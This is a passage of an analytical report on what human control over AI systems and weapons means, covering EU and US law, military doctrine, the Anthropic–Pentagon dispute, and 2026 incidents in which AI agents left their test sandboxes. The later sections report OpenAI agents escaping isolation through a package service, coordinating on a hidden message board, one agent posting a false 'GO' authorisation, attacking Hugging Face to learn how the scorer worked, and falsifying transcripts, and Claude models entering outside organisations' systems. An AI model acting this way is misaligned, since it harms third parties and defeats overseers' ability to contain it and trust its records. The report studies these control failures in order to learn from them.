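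Under the Directive's definition of "manufacturer's control", a manufacturer has control if it changes the product, or authorises or consents to somebody else's change, such as an added component or a software update. It also has control if it can supply updates, either itself or through another company. *Software providers beware*, from heise online, concludes that a manufacturer's responsibility no longer ends when the product reaches the customer.

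Suppose a company sells a robot lawnmower in 2027. Two years later it sends out an update that makes the mower worse at recognising obstacles, and the mower injures a neighbour's foot. The company can't escape liability by proving that the mower was safe on the day of the sale, because the update was under its control. The same can apply if the company knew about a security flaw and failed to supply an update to fix it. If the owner fits another firm's camera without the company's approval and the camera causes the accident, the company has a better defence.

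The first part of this definition resembles procedural authorisation because it depends on who approves a change. But the company may have no means of stopping the mower on the lawn, and the owner, who is standing next to it and can press the red button, doesn't have control in the Directive's sense. This is reasonable for a law that decides who pays for an injury, but a company with "control" under the Directive could not necessarily have prevented the injury at the time.

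The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, mainly concern access to the market. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping a system that is in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use.

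A recall can therefore end in a shutdown, but the Commission has to act through the provider. If thousands of companies have already downloaded a model, the provider may have no way to disable their copies. The process is also slow compared with an operator stopping a system directly. For AI systems under the exclusive supervision of the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, a national authority can request action but may wait four months to learn whether the Office intends to take any. If one of these systems needs an outside conformity assessment, the Commission is responsible for that assessment and so has a say before the system goes on sale. The Act doesn't cover research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions, so these powers give the Commission no general right to halt a training run.

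In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Between them, these laws regulate developers' procedures, disclosure and audits. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These include "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, but the law doesn't define "loss of control". New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

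These duties can still change what a developer does, because a company that has to publish its rule for pausing a dangerous model will find it harder to abandon the rule quietly. But a developer can report fully and accurately on a model that nobody was able to stop, and a framework is easier to follow if it sets a low standard. The table compares these laws with the other instruments.

| Instrument | Main sense of control | Who bears the duty | Gap |
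|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Real-time command, supported by oversight | Provider | No time limit for a stop and no test of effectiveness |
| AI Act, Article 5, live police searches | Procedural authorisation of each use | Police, with a judge or independent authority deciding | In an emergency, the search can begin before the decision |
| AI Act, Article 5, intimate images and child abuse material | Close to guaranteed enforcement | Mainly the provider | "Reliably prevent" allows some failures |
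| AI Act, Article 26 | Stop authority and oversight, with procedural authorisation for some police searches | Deployer | The deployer makes the first judgement of its overseers' competence |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Real-time command | Organisations that choose to follow it | The controller need not be a person |
| Product Liability Directive | Authority over changes and the ability to supply updates | Manufacturer | It compensates people after the damage |
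| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Procedural authorisation, through access to the market | Model provider | Most work before release is outside the Act |
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Procedural authorisation, through developers' own rules, disclosure and audits | Frontier developer | A report doesn't stop a model |

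## What does control mean for weapons that act without further orders?

The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so control of weapons depends mostly on military doctrine, national policy and the law of war. Armed forces needed a practical definition of control long before they used AI, for example to keep their gunners from hitting friendly aircraft.

US airspace doctrine distinguishes positive control from procedural control. Under positive control, a controller identifies, tracks and directs aircraft while they fly, using radar, transponders and radio. Procedural control relies on orders and procedures agreed beforehand, such as corridors, height limits and time slots.

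Suppose four helicopters have to cross a valley that artillery is firing over. Under positive control, a controller follows them on a screen and tells the gunners when to pause. Under procedural control, an order issued the night before reserves the valley for the helicopters from 6.00 to 6.20, and the gunners hold their fire during that time. Nobody has to give instructions during the crossing, but helicopters that arrive at 6.25 are in danger, and the guns stay silent for the full 20 minutes even if the helicopters cross in five.

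Commanders generally prefer positive control where radar and radio are reliable, because the controller can adapt to delays and fit more aircraft into the same space. They rely more on procedural control where hills block the radar, the enemy jams the radio or there are too many small drones to direct one by one. Most forces combine the two and keep the procedures as a fallback.

Positive control is a form of real-time command. Procedural control is narrower than procedural authorisation because it limits what an approved aircraft may do but doesn't determine who approves it.

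A weapon that chooses its own targets may be under procedural control alone. Suppose a brigade launches an armed drone that circles over a 10-by-10-kilometre area for up to 40 minutes. It searches for signals from enemy air-defence radars and dives into the first radar it recognises. The enemy is jamming the radio, so nobody can call the drone back. An officer chose the area, the time and the type of target, but doesn't know which radar the drone will hit, or when.

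### Never without an order, always with one

The problem of control is most extreme for nuclear weapons. Leaders want them always to work when properly ordered and never to go off otherwise, but measures that serve one aim tend to hinder the other. Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma" in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992).

The two-person rule helps meet the "never" requirement. US forces require two authorised people to be present whenever anyone works with a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Like double approval of software, the rule works only if the two people don't conspire.

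Coded locks, known as permissive action links, depend less on the crew's loyalty. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American nuclear weapons stationed in NATO countries. A weapon with such a lock will not arm without the right code, which the crew is supposed to receive only with an order to use the weapon. The lock guarantees enforcement of a procedural rule. But the weapon will also arm for a thief who has the code, and the lock can't prevent a foolish order from a president with the authority to give it.

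Each lock also adds a way for an authorised launch to fail. If an attack killed everyone who held the codes, the surviving weapons would be useless, and an enemy would have a reason to strike those people first. Britain has given more weight to "always". Its missile submarines can launch without a code from outside, and each carries a handwritten letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, claimed that the US Air Force for years set the unlocking code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch, which would have let any crew unlock them. The Air Force has denied this.

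All these measures work before launch. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile once it has left its silo, so some of the world's most strictly authorised weapons allow no real-time command in flight. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2024 White House framework that applied the same priority to AI. The framework prohibited federal agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

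### Meaningful human control

In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed "meaningful human control" as the standard for autonomous weapons. The group started from the premises that it is unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, does not have enough control.

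The second premise addresses a weakness in talk about humans in and on the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, points out that whether someone is in the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but only on the loop if it consists of adjusting the car's speed. Likewise, the officer who launches the brigade's drone is in the loop if it starts with the launch, and outside it if it starts when the drone detects a radar. The phrase also doesn't specify how well she must understand what she is doing, and it draws attention away from decisions other people made earlier.

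The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on a theory of moral responsibility under which people control their actions if they act through a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. They derived two conditions for control over a machine from this theory.

The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The brigade has a reason to destroy a radar that guides missiles at its aircraft, but not one that guides airliners or one whose crew is surrendering, which it has a reason to spare. If the drone may encounter all of these cases and can't tell them apart, it doesn't meet the condition.

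The "tracing" condition requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one of its designers or users who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. Suppose an engineer knows that the drone sometimes mistakes an airport's radar for a military one, but doesn't know where the brigade will use it. The officer knows there is an airport nearby but believes the drone never makes mistakes. The condition fails because neither of them has all the necessary knowledge.

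Neither condition requires anyone to be able to stop the drone. If it reliably responds to the right reasons and the officer understands what it might do, she has meaningful control even while the enemy is jamming the radio. An operator with a working abort button technically has real-time command, but if he has only two seconds to judge a blurred picture, he may not understand enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

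This is a plausible account of responsibility, but it makes heavy demands on the machine. Recognising that a radar crew is surrendering is much harder than recognising a radio signal. In practice, the officer has to compensate by keeping the drone away from situations it can't judge. Suppose there is on average one civilian radar of a confusing type for every 500 square kilometres, and the drone has a 10 per cent chance of attacking one if it flies past. The risk of a mistaken attack in the brigade's area of 100 square kilometres is then about

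(100/500) × 0.10 = 0.02

or one mission in 50. If the officer reduces the area to 5 kilometres by 5, the risk falls to one in 200. She can do this without a radio link, though the drone is also less likely to find the enemy's radar. But if a school bus stops beside that radar during the mission, the smaller area doesn't help, and nobody can intervene.

Critics also object that each word in "meaningful human control" is ambiguous. "Meaningful" may describe the person, who must be competent, or the control, which must give that person enough time and information to make a difference. It can also refer to the decisions that people should make themselves, such as who lives or dies. "Human" may mean the designer, the operator, the government or the civilians near the target, and some writers use it for a human-like way of deciding that a machine could imitate. "Control" can apply to the training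 data, the choice of area or each individual strike. Two diplomats could therefore both support meaningful human control while one wants a person to approve every attack and the other wants better software.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control among people at different stages of the weapon's life. Developers choose the training data and design the display. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and limit its targets, area and time. Operators guide it, observe it and end attacks. The article argues that operators may have the least control of the three because they are prone to fatigue and to trusting the machine too much, even though public debate concentrates on them.

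This matches the example, in which the officer's choice of area gives more control than a last-minute abort could. But because responsibility is shared, the developers may expect commanders to keep the drone away from airports, while the commanders expect the drone to recognise them. The article therefore asks states to specify who makes which judgement and when.

### Appropriate judgement or the power to intervene?

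The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever such weapons use force. US diplomats have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level of human involvement suits every weapon and situation.

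The directive relies heavily on procedural authorisation. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them. Some systems are exempt, including certain supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

The weapon itself must also complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. The brigade's drone has no radio link, so it must break off after 40 minutes or at the edge of the area. The directive doesn't require anyone to be able to call the drone back before then.

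The Modern War Institute at West Point criticises the policy for stating a requirement without supplying a mechanism. Nothing built into a weapon guarantees that anyone will exercise the necessary judgement before it acts. The criticism of the text is fair, though the senior reviews give officials a chance to demand a mechanism for each weapon. DiNapoli believes the department already applies meaningful human control in a "disjointed form" and should openly adopt it as its standard for selecting and attacking targets.

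Other governments want a person to remain able to intervene. They often draw on 2021 recommendations from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war. The ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on targets, duration, area and scale, along with human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. The brigade's drone meets the directive's requirement for limits in time and area, but it would fail a strict requirement that a person be able to intervene as soon as the jamming started.

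Militaries have practical reasons to resist such a requirement. A radio link can reveal where the operator is, and an enemy who breaks into it may be able to redirect the weapon. A ship under attack from several missiles may have only seconds to respond. Engineers could preserve human control by making the drone abandon its mission whenever it loses the link, but an enemy could then defeat it with a jammer. This is a version of the nuclear dilemma, because guaranteeing that a person can stop the weapon makes it less reliable.

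### How the UN talks have worded it

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks have mostly avoided choosing between the two approaches. In 2019 the countries endorsed guiding principles under which humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles also allow the interaction between humans and machines to take "various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life. Governments that rely on testing before deployment and governments that want an abort button can both accept this wording.

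In 2025 the chair's draft for the expert group used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined "judgement", the Americans' preferred word, with "control", the word their critics preferred. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the group later reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding.

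The treaty's Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, was supposed to decide what to do with these elements. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, possibly as a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026.

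The verb mattered because many governments had wanted a mandate to "negotiate" a treaty, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

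The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the conference's chair called the mandate a "concrete result" that would help determine which weapons to ban and which to regulate. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to an October UN resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. A binding treaty would still not settle the argument over wording. If it required only "context-appropriate" control, each army would have to decide whether 40 minutes without a radio link was appropriate.

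In the meantime, existing law applies to autonomous weapons. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to be able to stop the drone.

### Control over soldiers

The law of war also has a test of control, which helps determine when a superior is criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set it out in 1998 in a case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia. The superior must have had "effective control", meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. The superior must also have known, or had reason to know, about the crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures.

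The test is whether a person held actual power, with or without a formal title. The tribunal convicted Zdravko Mucić, who had run the camp in practice, even though the prosecution could not show that he had been formally appointed. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić because his influence in the area did not amount to command over the camp. This resembles the difference between an overseer who has a stop button and one whose orders people obey.

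Suppose a lieutenant in the brigade deliberately sends a drone to attack a village market, and the colonel can't recall it. If he knew about her plan, he could have forbidden the launch or relieved her of command. If he learns about it afterwards, he can have her investigated. He therefore has effective control over the lieutenant, although he has none over the drone in flight. The legal test doesn't require real-time command of the weapon, so a commander who could not have stopped the attack in progress may still be guilty if he did nothing before or after it.

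How much a commander has to do depends on his circumstances. In 2018 the appeal judges of the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. The majority found that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate soldiers in another country.

The doctrine works less well if the drone attacks an airport's radar by mistake. A drone can't commit a crime, and punishing it would be pointless. If no subordinate intended the attack or was criminally reckless, there is no crime for the colonel to answer for as a superior. Human Rights Watch called this an accountability gap in *Mind the Gap* (2015). The colonel may still be guilty for his own decision if he knew that the drone couldn't reliably tell radars apart and ordered its use near an airport anyway. His country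 may also owe compensation.

"Effective control" has another meaning in the law of state responsibility. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice asked whether the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the Contra rebels broke the law. That test concerns whether a government directed an operation, so being able to punish the rebels afterwards would not meet it.

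### The supplier's limits

In 2026 a dispute over Anthropic's Claude models raised the question of how much control a supplier has over a system the military already uses. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using special versions of them, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

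That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Hegseth announced the exclusion. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

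Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also claimed that the company wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

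In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic denied having any technical means of disabling or altering Claude once it is running on the department's classified systems. The company also said that it has no access to the model there and can't see how anyone uses it. Anthropic could influence the model only before deployment, and the government then tested each model before using it. Anthropic added that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the contract instead of arguing about it in public.

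The evidence supported Anthropic on the technical point. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technologically. A monitor in Claude Gov recorded risk scores, but Anthropic couldn't see them and the monitor couldn't intervene. Anthropic also couldn't update a deployed model, only train a new one to replace it. By the time of the ruling, the government had retreated from its claim about secret access and relied mainly on a lack of trust in the company.

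The table separates the powers that the dispute tended to run together.

| Power | Who had it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse some tasks | Anthropic, before delivery | Shape how the model responds, without a guarantee |
| Test and approve each model | The department and cloud providers, before use | Keep an unsuitable model out of operations |
| Forbid certain uses | Anthropic, through the contract | Make those uses a breach, without blocking them |
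| Alter or shut down a deployed model | Not Anthropic | – |
| Supply a newer model or refuse to | Anthropic | Affect later operations |

The department's fear of an "approval role" makes more sense as a complaint about the contract, which would have required an officer who wanted to use Claude for a prohibited purpose at three in the morning to call Anthropic for permission. The software would not have stopped him from going ahead without it, and Anthropic would not have known. But an officer who respects contracts would have waited, so the restriction would have limited him even though Anthropic had no way to enforce it.

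The District Court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The court also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in one procurement law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The department remained free to buy AI from other companies.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under another law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever the motive. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing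 that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered authorised and necessary.

The appeals court was therefore concerned with what Anthropic could do before delivery. If a supplier trains a model to refuse a task, the model can refuse an officer's request in the middle of an operation without any further action by the company. The department could test for such refusals itself, and the California judge observed that the record did not explain why those tests would be inadequate. But tests can't cover every request, so some refusals might appear only in use.

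The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump research group that filed a brief for the government, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology can endanger operations even if the supplier means no harm. This is true, but it applies to any supplier whose product the department can't easily replace. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law more narrowly, writing that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

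Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

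## Which kinds of control failed when AI agents exceeded their permissions in 2026?

The dispute over Claude was about what a supplier might do to a model the military already used. The year's best-documented failures of control happened at an earlier stage, when developers lost track of agents they were still training or testing.

In the largest incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The test gives each agent a piece of flawed software and measures whether the agent can exploit the flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, without internet access. The agents could use one internal service to install software packages. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

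### From the first signs to the attack

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet and exchanged messages during training | An internal team, at about that time | The leaders who handled the July incident remained unaware of the message board |
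| 27 June | Scanned the research network during an ExploitGym run | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service, after taking administrator control of it | A monitoring system, then incident responders | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | – | – | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
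| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI until 19 July | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A monitoring tool | Stopped the test, found the link to Hugging Face and informed the company |
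| 23–29 July | – | – | Shut down the family of models behind the attack, including a further copy found on 29 July |

On 20 July, 55 days after 26 May, OpenAI recognised what its agents had done. The message board began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

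METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the new board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out the answers by other means, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on their attempts to look up solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve their scores.

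Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their permissions. One reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another agent, which had no right to give permission, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, reasoning that "GO authorization arrived". Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

### What existed on paper, and what worked

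OpenAI nominally had all three kinds of control. The test's rules barred agents from using the internet or communicating with each other, the sandbox was supposed to enforce those rules, and staff were on call to respond to alerts.

The enforcement failed first. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, which gave the agents no direct connection to the internet. But the package service could reach the internet, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in it that gave them an indirect connection. Many separate workloads also shared one login to that service. The sandbox therefore guaranteed isolation only as long as nobody could misuse the package service.

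Real-time command worked when responders used it. In the first hours of 20 July, they ended processes that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts, disabled the places where the agents exchanged messages, and blocked all ExploitGym runs. On 27 June, on-call staff had traced suspicious activity to the same type of test and advised letting it continue. They seem to have had a way to stop the run and somebody to ask, but they misjudged the danger.

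OpenAI's staff had no second chance to judge the attack on Hugging Face in time. The agents went from a first foothold to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the attack began and concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI discovered the connection to the attack only when its staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' stored files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the passwords.

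OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. That would have been fast enough to interrupt a 13-hour intrusion. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

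Stopping one test also left other copies of the model running. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with this family of models, but six days later it found another copy. It is building a tool that lets responders find and halt tests across the company by task or type of agent. Without such a tool, whoever has the authority to stop a model also needs to know everywhere it is running.

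The decision to resume on 7 July was a failure of procedural authorisation. Staff had closed the known security hole, removed the shared login from new workloads and restricted the requests agents could send to the package service. Agents were back on the internet soon after midnight on 8 July. The repairs addressed the method agents had used to take over the service in June, but the agents still had a reason to look for another way out. The people responding knew about the flaw but did not know what the message board meant. OpenAI does not name anyone who approved the restart, and it has since promised clearer rules on who may stop a run or approve its restart.

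### The pauses of August and September

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model most responsible for the attack. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had since paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work. This wider pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy.

OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. The company wanted to run smaller experiments first, to see how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

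About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it contained the incident, and it again paused the training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models.

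The agents in September had no more formal permission to use the internet than those in July. The barrier failed again, but this time the access was limited, and OpenAI stopped much more than one test in response. Real-time command therefore appears to have worked better than in July, but the evidence for this is OpenAI's own statement.

The conditions for restarting were also stricter than in July. OpenAI barred internet access, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangement as an "offline world" with several layers of isolation. OpenAI also had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training.

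This was a much better test than the one in July, when OpenAI had closed a hole and waited to see what happened. But OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. An agent might still find a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect.

According to The Straits Times, one of the weaknesses METR and Redwood found in a pilot review earlier in the year could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training on 1 October, so most outsiders learned of the decision three weeks after training had resumed.

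### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models reached the internet from another company's test environment and entered real organisations' live systems without authorisation. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and that the first three incidents dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest incident.

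The Claude models had no permission to enter these organisations, but the barrier that should have kept them out was not working. Real-time command did not help either, because Anthropic only found the incidents later, in old records. Using another company's environment may have made the mistake easier to miss, since each company could assume that the other had checked the connection.

A check before each run could prevent some of these failures. A program inside the test environment would try to contact an outside address, and the test would start only if the attempt failed. Software would then enforce isolation that had previously been only a rule. The check would detect an open connection, but it would not have detected the unknown flaws at OpenAI, where the direct connection was closed.

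Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of about one in 35,000, if each incident involved one transcript. An incident is therefore unlikely in any single test, but a developer that ran a million similar tests would expect about 28. The rate includes only the incidents that the search found.

### How much of this can outsiders check?

Most of the evidence about people's decisions comes from the companies that made those decisions. METR's investigation was independent in important ways. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for six days and examined about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

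But OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they read almost nothing from before 7 July. They did not investigate the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's response or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. There is therefore independent evidence of what the agents did in July, but much less about why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

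The agents' records also have weaknesses. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the command shown was not the one they had run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if METR and OpenAI examined different records, but the discrepancy matters to anyone who relies on a transcript to reconstruct an incident. METR also had to delegate much of its reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

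According to The Decoder, METR would want a fuller investigation to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and examine whether the developer's fixes addressed the causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

These cases are also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because there are few of them and they come mainly from training and testing. OpenAI's tests ran without safeguards that customers' agents have. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise systems outside its ExploitGym task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is not a guarantee, since a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and in July a single agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

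*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies of earlier models and found that none gave strong grounds for expecting the same results outside the experiment. The 2026 incidents are more informative in one respect, because the agents affected real companies, but the incidents don't show how the same models would behave with different tasks and safeguards.

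There may also be incidents that nobody has found. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July and has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Until then, those organisations had no warning from OpenAI to prompt them to investigate their own systems or replace a stolen password.

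Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe a brief of 21 September in which the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. This caution about OpenAI's success on 20 July is sensible, especially since the agents had already finished their attack on Hugging Face by then.

### Were the barriers at fault, or the people?

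An engineer could argue that the barriers failed and that procedures were a distraction. Agents reached the internet through software flaws at OpenAI and through configuration errors in September and at Anthropic. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff did much of what a good procedure requires when they opened an incident, took the damaged service offline and repaired it before resuming. The agents still escaped again, and approval from a more senior manager would not have fixed the remaining flaws.

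This is a strong argument for better barriers, especially at Anthropic, where closing a connection would have prevented the problem. It doesn't explain why the failure at OpenAI lasted so long. Agents had been reaching the internet since May, and OpenAI staff had seen it, but training continued. The model that drove the attack learned during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI found that training rewarded some of its cheating and unauthorised communication. By July, a new barrier had to contain a model with more practice at getting round the old one. Stopping the training run in May might have prevented some of that practice.

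The other reading is that the permissions were too broad and that nobody was responsible for weak signals. The agents' access was broad, because so many of them shared a login to a service with its own connection to the outside, but their formal permission was narrow and excluded the internet and contact with each other. OpenAI also let them work for a very long time on tasks that might have had no solution, and the agents that did the most reasoning were more likely to join the message board. A limit on effort, or a way to report that a task was impossible, might have reduced the pressure to look elsewhere for a solution.

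Somebody was on call on 27 June and made a decision, so it is also too strong to say that nobody was responsible. But OpenAI seems to have lacked a person who received all the signals and could consider them together.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that one suspicious event in 100 comes from a serious failure of containment, and that each of three signs is ten times as likely to appear in a serious failure as in a harmless event. Someone who sees one sign should put the odds of a serious failure at

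(1/99) × 10 ≈ 0.10

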